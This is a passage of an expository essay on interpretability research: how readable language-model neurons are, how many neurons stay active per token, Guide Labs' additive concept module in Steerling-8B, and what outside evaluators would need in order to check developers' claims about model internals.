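Claims of presence are easier to make if a model's own neurons are readable. Cammarata found readable neurons in an image model and reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. By contrast, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

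Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that extend a concept as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this counts as one job is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

The companion paper has more precise measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. They reported that:

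- setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%;
- most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others;
- from a written description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text;
- activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

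The researchers also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because a wrong description would rarely lead to such a text.

Other groups have found support for the same idea. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on seemingly unrelated texts, about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but promotes "John" in both.

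### Testing the claims about neurons

On the example curve from the section on scale, the 2.9% rise in loss, from 2 to 2.058, is equivalent to training with about a third of the compute. The real figure depends on the model's own curve. An average over ordinary text is also weak evidence about rare behaviour, which might depend on the activations that were set to zero.

A description can pass a comparison with random text even if it is too broad. For example, "sport" would distinguish passages that activate a neuron for tennis from random ones. Passages about other sports would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions, which tests whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. To show that training produced the readable structure, a researcher would also need to describe neurons in an untrained copy of the model, because Heap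 and colleagues found that description scores for sparse autoencoders can be similar in trained and random networks.

A smaller share of active neurons can still be a larger number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary (dense) models:

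| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons their rule keeps rose from 8% to about 18%. The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model Goodfire studied, where routing depends less on the token.

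The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, argues that a theory of neurons should be judged by its predictions in new situations. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. As a baseline, it proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Van der Ben and colleagues found that their scores for feature descriptions changed greatly with the collection of texts, which is a reason to take this argument seriously.

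Goodfire sells interpretability work and so benefits if neurons turn out to be readable, but its measurements are specific enough for others to repeat, and inneratom-ai has begun to do so. The measurements are reasonable evidence that many neurons in current models have describable functions. They give little support to claims that a model lacks something, because even a description of every neuron would not cover combinations of neurons, and a set of 286,000 active neurons has about 10<sup>86,000</sup> subsets.

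### Building models that can be checked

Another approach is to design a model so that certain claims are easy to check. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), the company Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Just before the output, a special module splits the model's internal state into contributions from named concepts and a remainder. The score for each possible next token y is then

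score(y) = sum of the concept contributions + remainder

Suppose the score for "goal" is 5, with 3 from "football", 1 from "news" and 1 from the remainder. Removing "football" must lower the score to 2, because the module only adds. (The probabilities calculated from the scores don't add in this way.)

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if it meets five conditions:

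| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated error |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the kind of intervention used |
| Interpretation | The description of each variable is accurate |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a stated share of the output |

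A probe's direction can fail the first condition because the model may never use that direction. Replacing a word with a blank usually fails the third condition because most models were never trained on blanks. Steerling avoids this problem because it was trained to fill in masked words.

Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale, while the company's measures of interpretability improved. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results, and it designed the model, the list of over 33,000 concepts and the measures of interpretability. Independent tests would therefore be valuable, especially tests of whether the descriptions are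 accurate.

The design makes it easy to check that a named variable didn't affect the output. At the module, everything that affects the output passes through a named concept or the remainder, so if the "football" variable contributes zero, it has no other route. But information about football could still pass through the remainder or through a concept with a different name. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. The module also doesn't show how the earlier layers, which are an ordinary transformer, computed that a concept was present. Guide Labs says its definition doesn't amount to full transparency.

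A model that was additive throughout would be much easier to certify. Gokavarapu and colleagues consider functions of the form

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g<sub>d</sub>(x<sub>d</sub>)

If each input can vary independently, the maximum of an additive function f is the constant c plus the sum of the maximums of its parts. If each part also only rises or only falls, its maximum is at one end of its range. With 50 inputs, a verifier needs 100 evaluations instead of checking all 2<sup>50</sup> combinations of endpoints. An additive function can't represent how "not" reverses the meaning of "terrible", so a language model can be additive only in some of its steps.

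### What an outside evaluator would need

A developer's certificate is worth more if someone else can check it, which first requires a precise claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify. To make a structural claim checkable, the developer would have to specify the exact model version, the components, the set of inputs, the interventions and the allowed error, preferably before running the test.

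The evaluator would also need enough access to repeat the measurement. For a claim of presence or sufficiency, the evaluator must be able to read and change activations, choose new inputs, and run the same instrument on random networks and positive controls. For a claim of absence, the evaluator must be free to choose which components to remove, because a developer could otherwise offer only combinations that support the claim. A proof requires less trust, because anyone with the weights and a proof checker can confirm it, however the developer found it. In every case, the evaluator must confirm that the certified weights are the ones in use, since further training could invalidate the certificate.

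Access to the finished model may not be enough. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the most serious risks arise while companies use models internally, before release, and that evaluators should therefore have the same access as employees. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and Goodfire, but Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that their access falls short of that standard. Access also doesn't validate an assessor's instruments. For example, an assessor who uses neuron descriptions still has to show that the descriptions work on the company's model.

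### What would show that each claim is within reach

| Claim | Evidence that it is within reach | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A property is present | Descriptions predict activations on unfamiliar kinds of text, and do much better than in untrained networks | The advantage disappears on new text or against untrained networks |
| A set of components is sufficient | Circuits keep working on inputs chosen by outsiders as models grow | Circuits work only if they include most of the model |
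| Nothing else contributes | Auditors reliably find hidden backups in large models | Auditors miss backups that involve several components |
| A property holds on all inputs | Verification time grows slowly with the size of trained networks | Bounds become useless as trained networks grow, or someone proves that typical trained networks are hard |

Researchers could start on the third claim now. One team would train a large model to contain backups, including some that act only when three or more other components are missing. A second team would try to find them without knowing how many there are. Repeating this with larger groups of missing components would show how complex a backup can be before the search fails. The teams could also measure whether interactions between components weaken as groups get larger. If they do, tests of pairs and triples might support a useful bound on the interactions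 in larger groups, at least for the kinds of input tested.

To test the fourth claim, researchers could run complete verifiers on networks of increasing size that were trained in the usual way, checking the same property over the same region of inputs each time. If the running time doubled with every few added units, complete proofs would stay limited to small networks or small regions. Developers would then have to rely on looser bounds or on estimates of the probability of failure, and so far the estimates that beat sampling are mostly for random networks.
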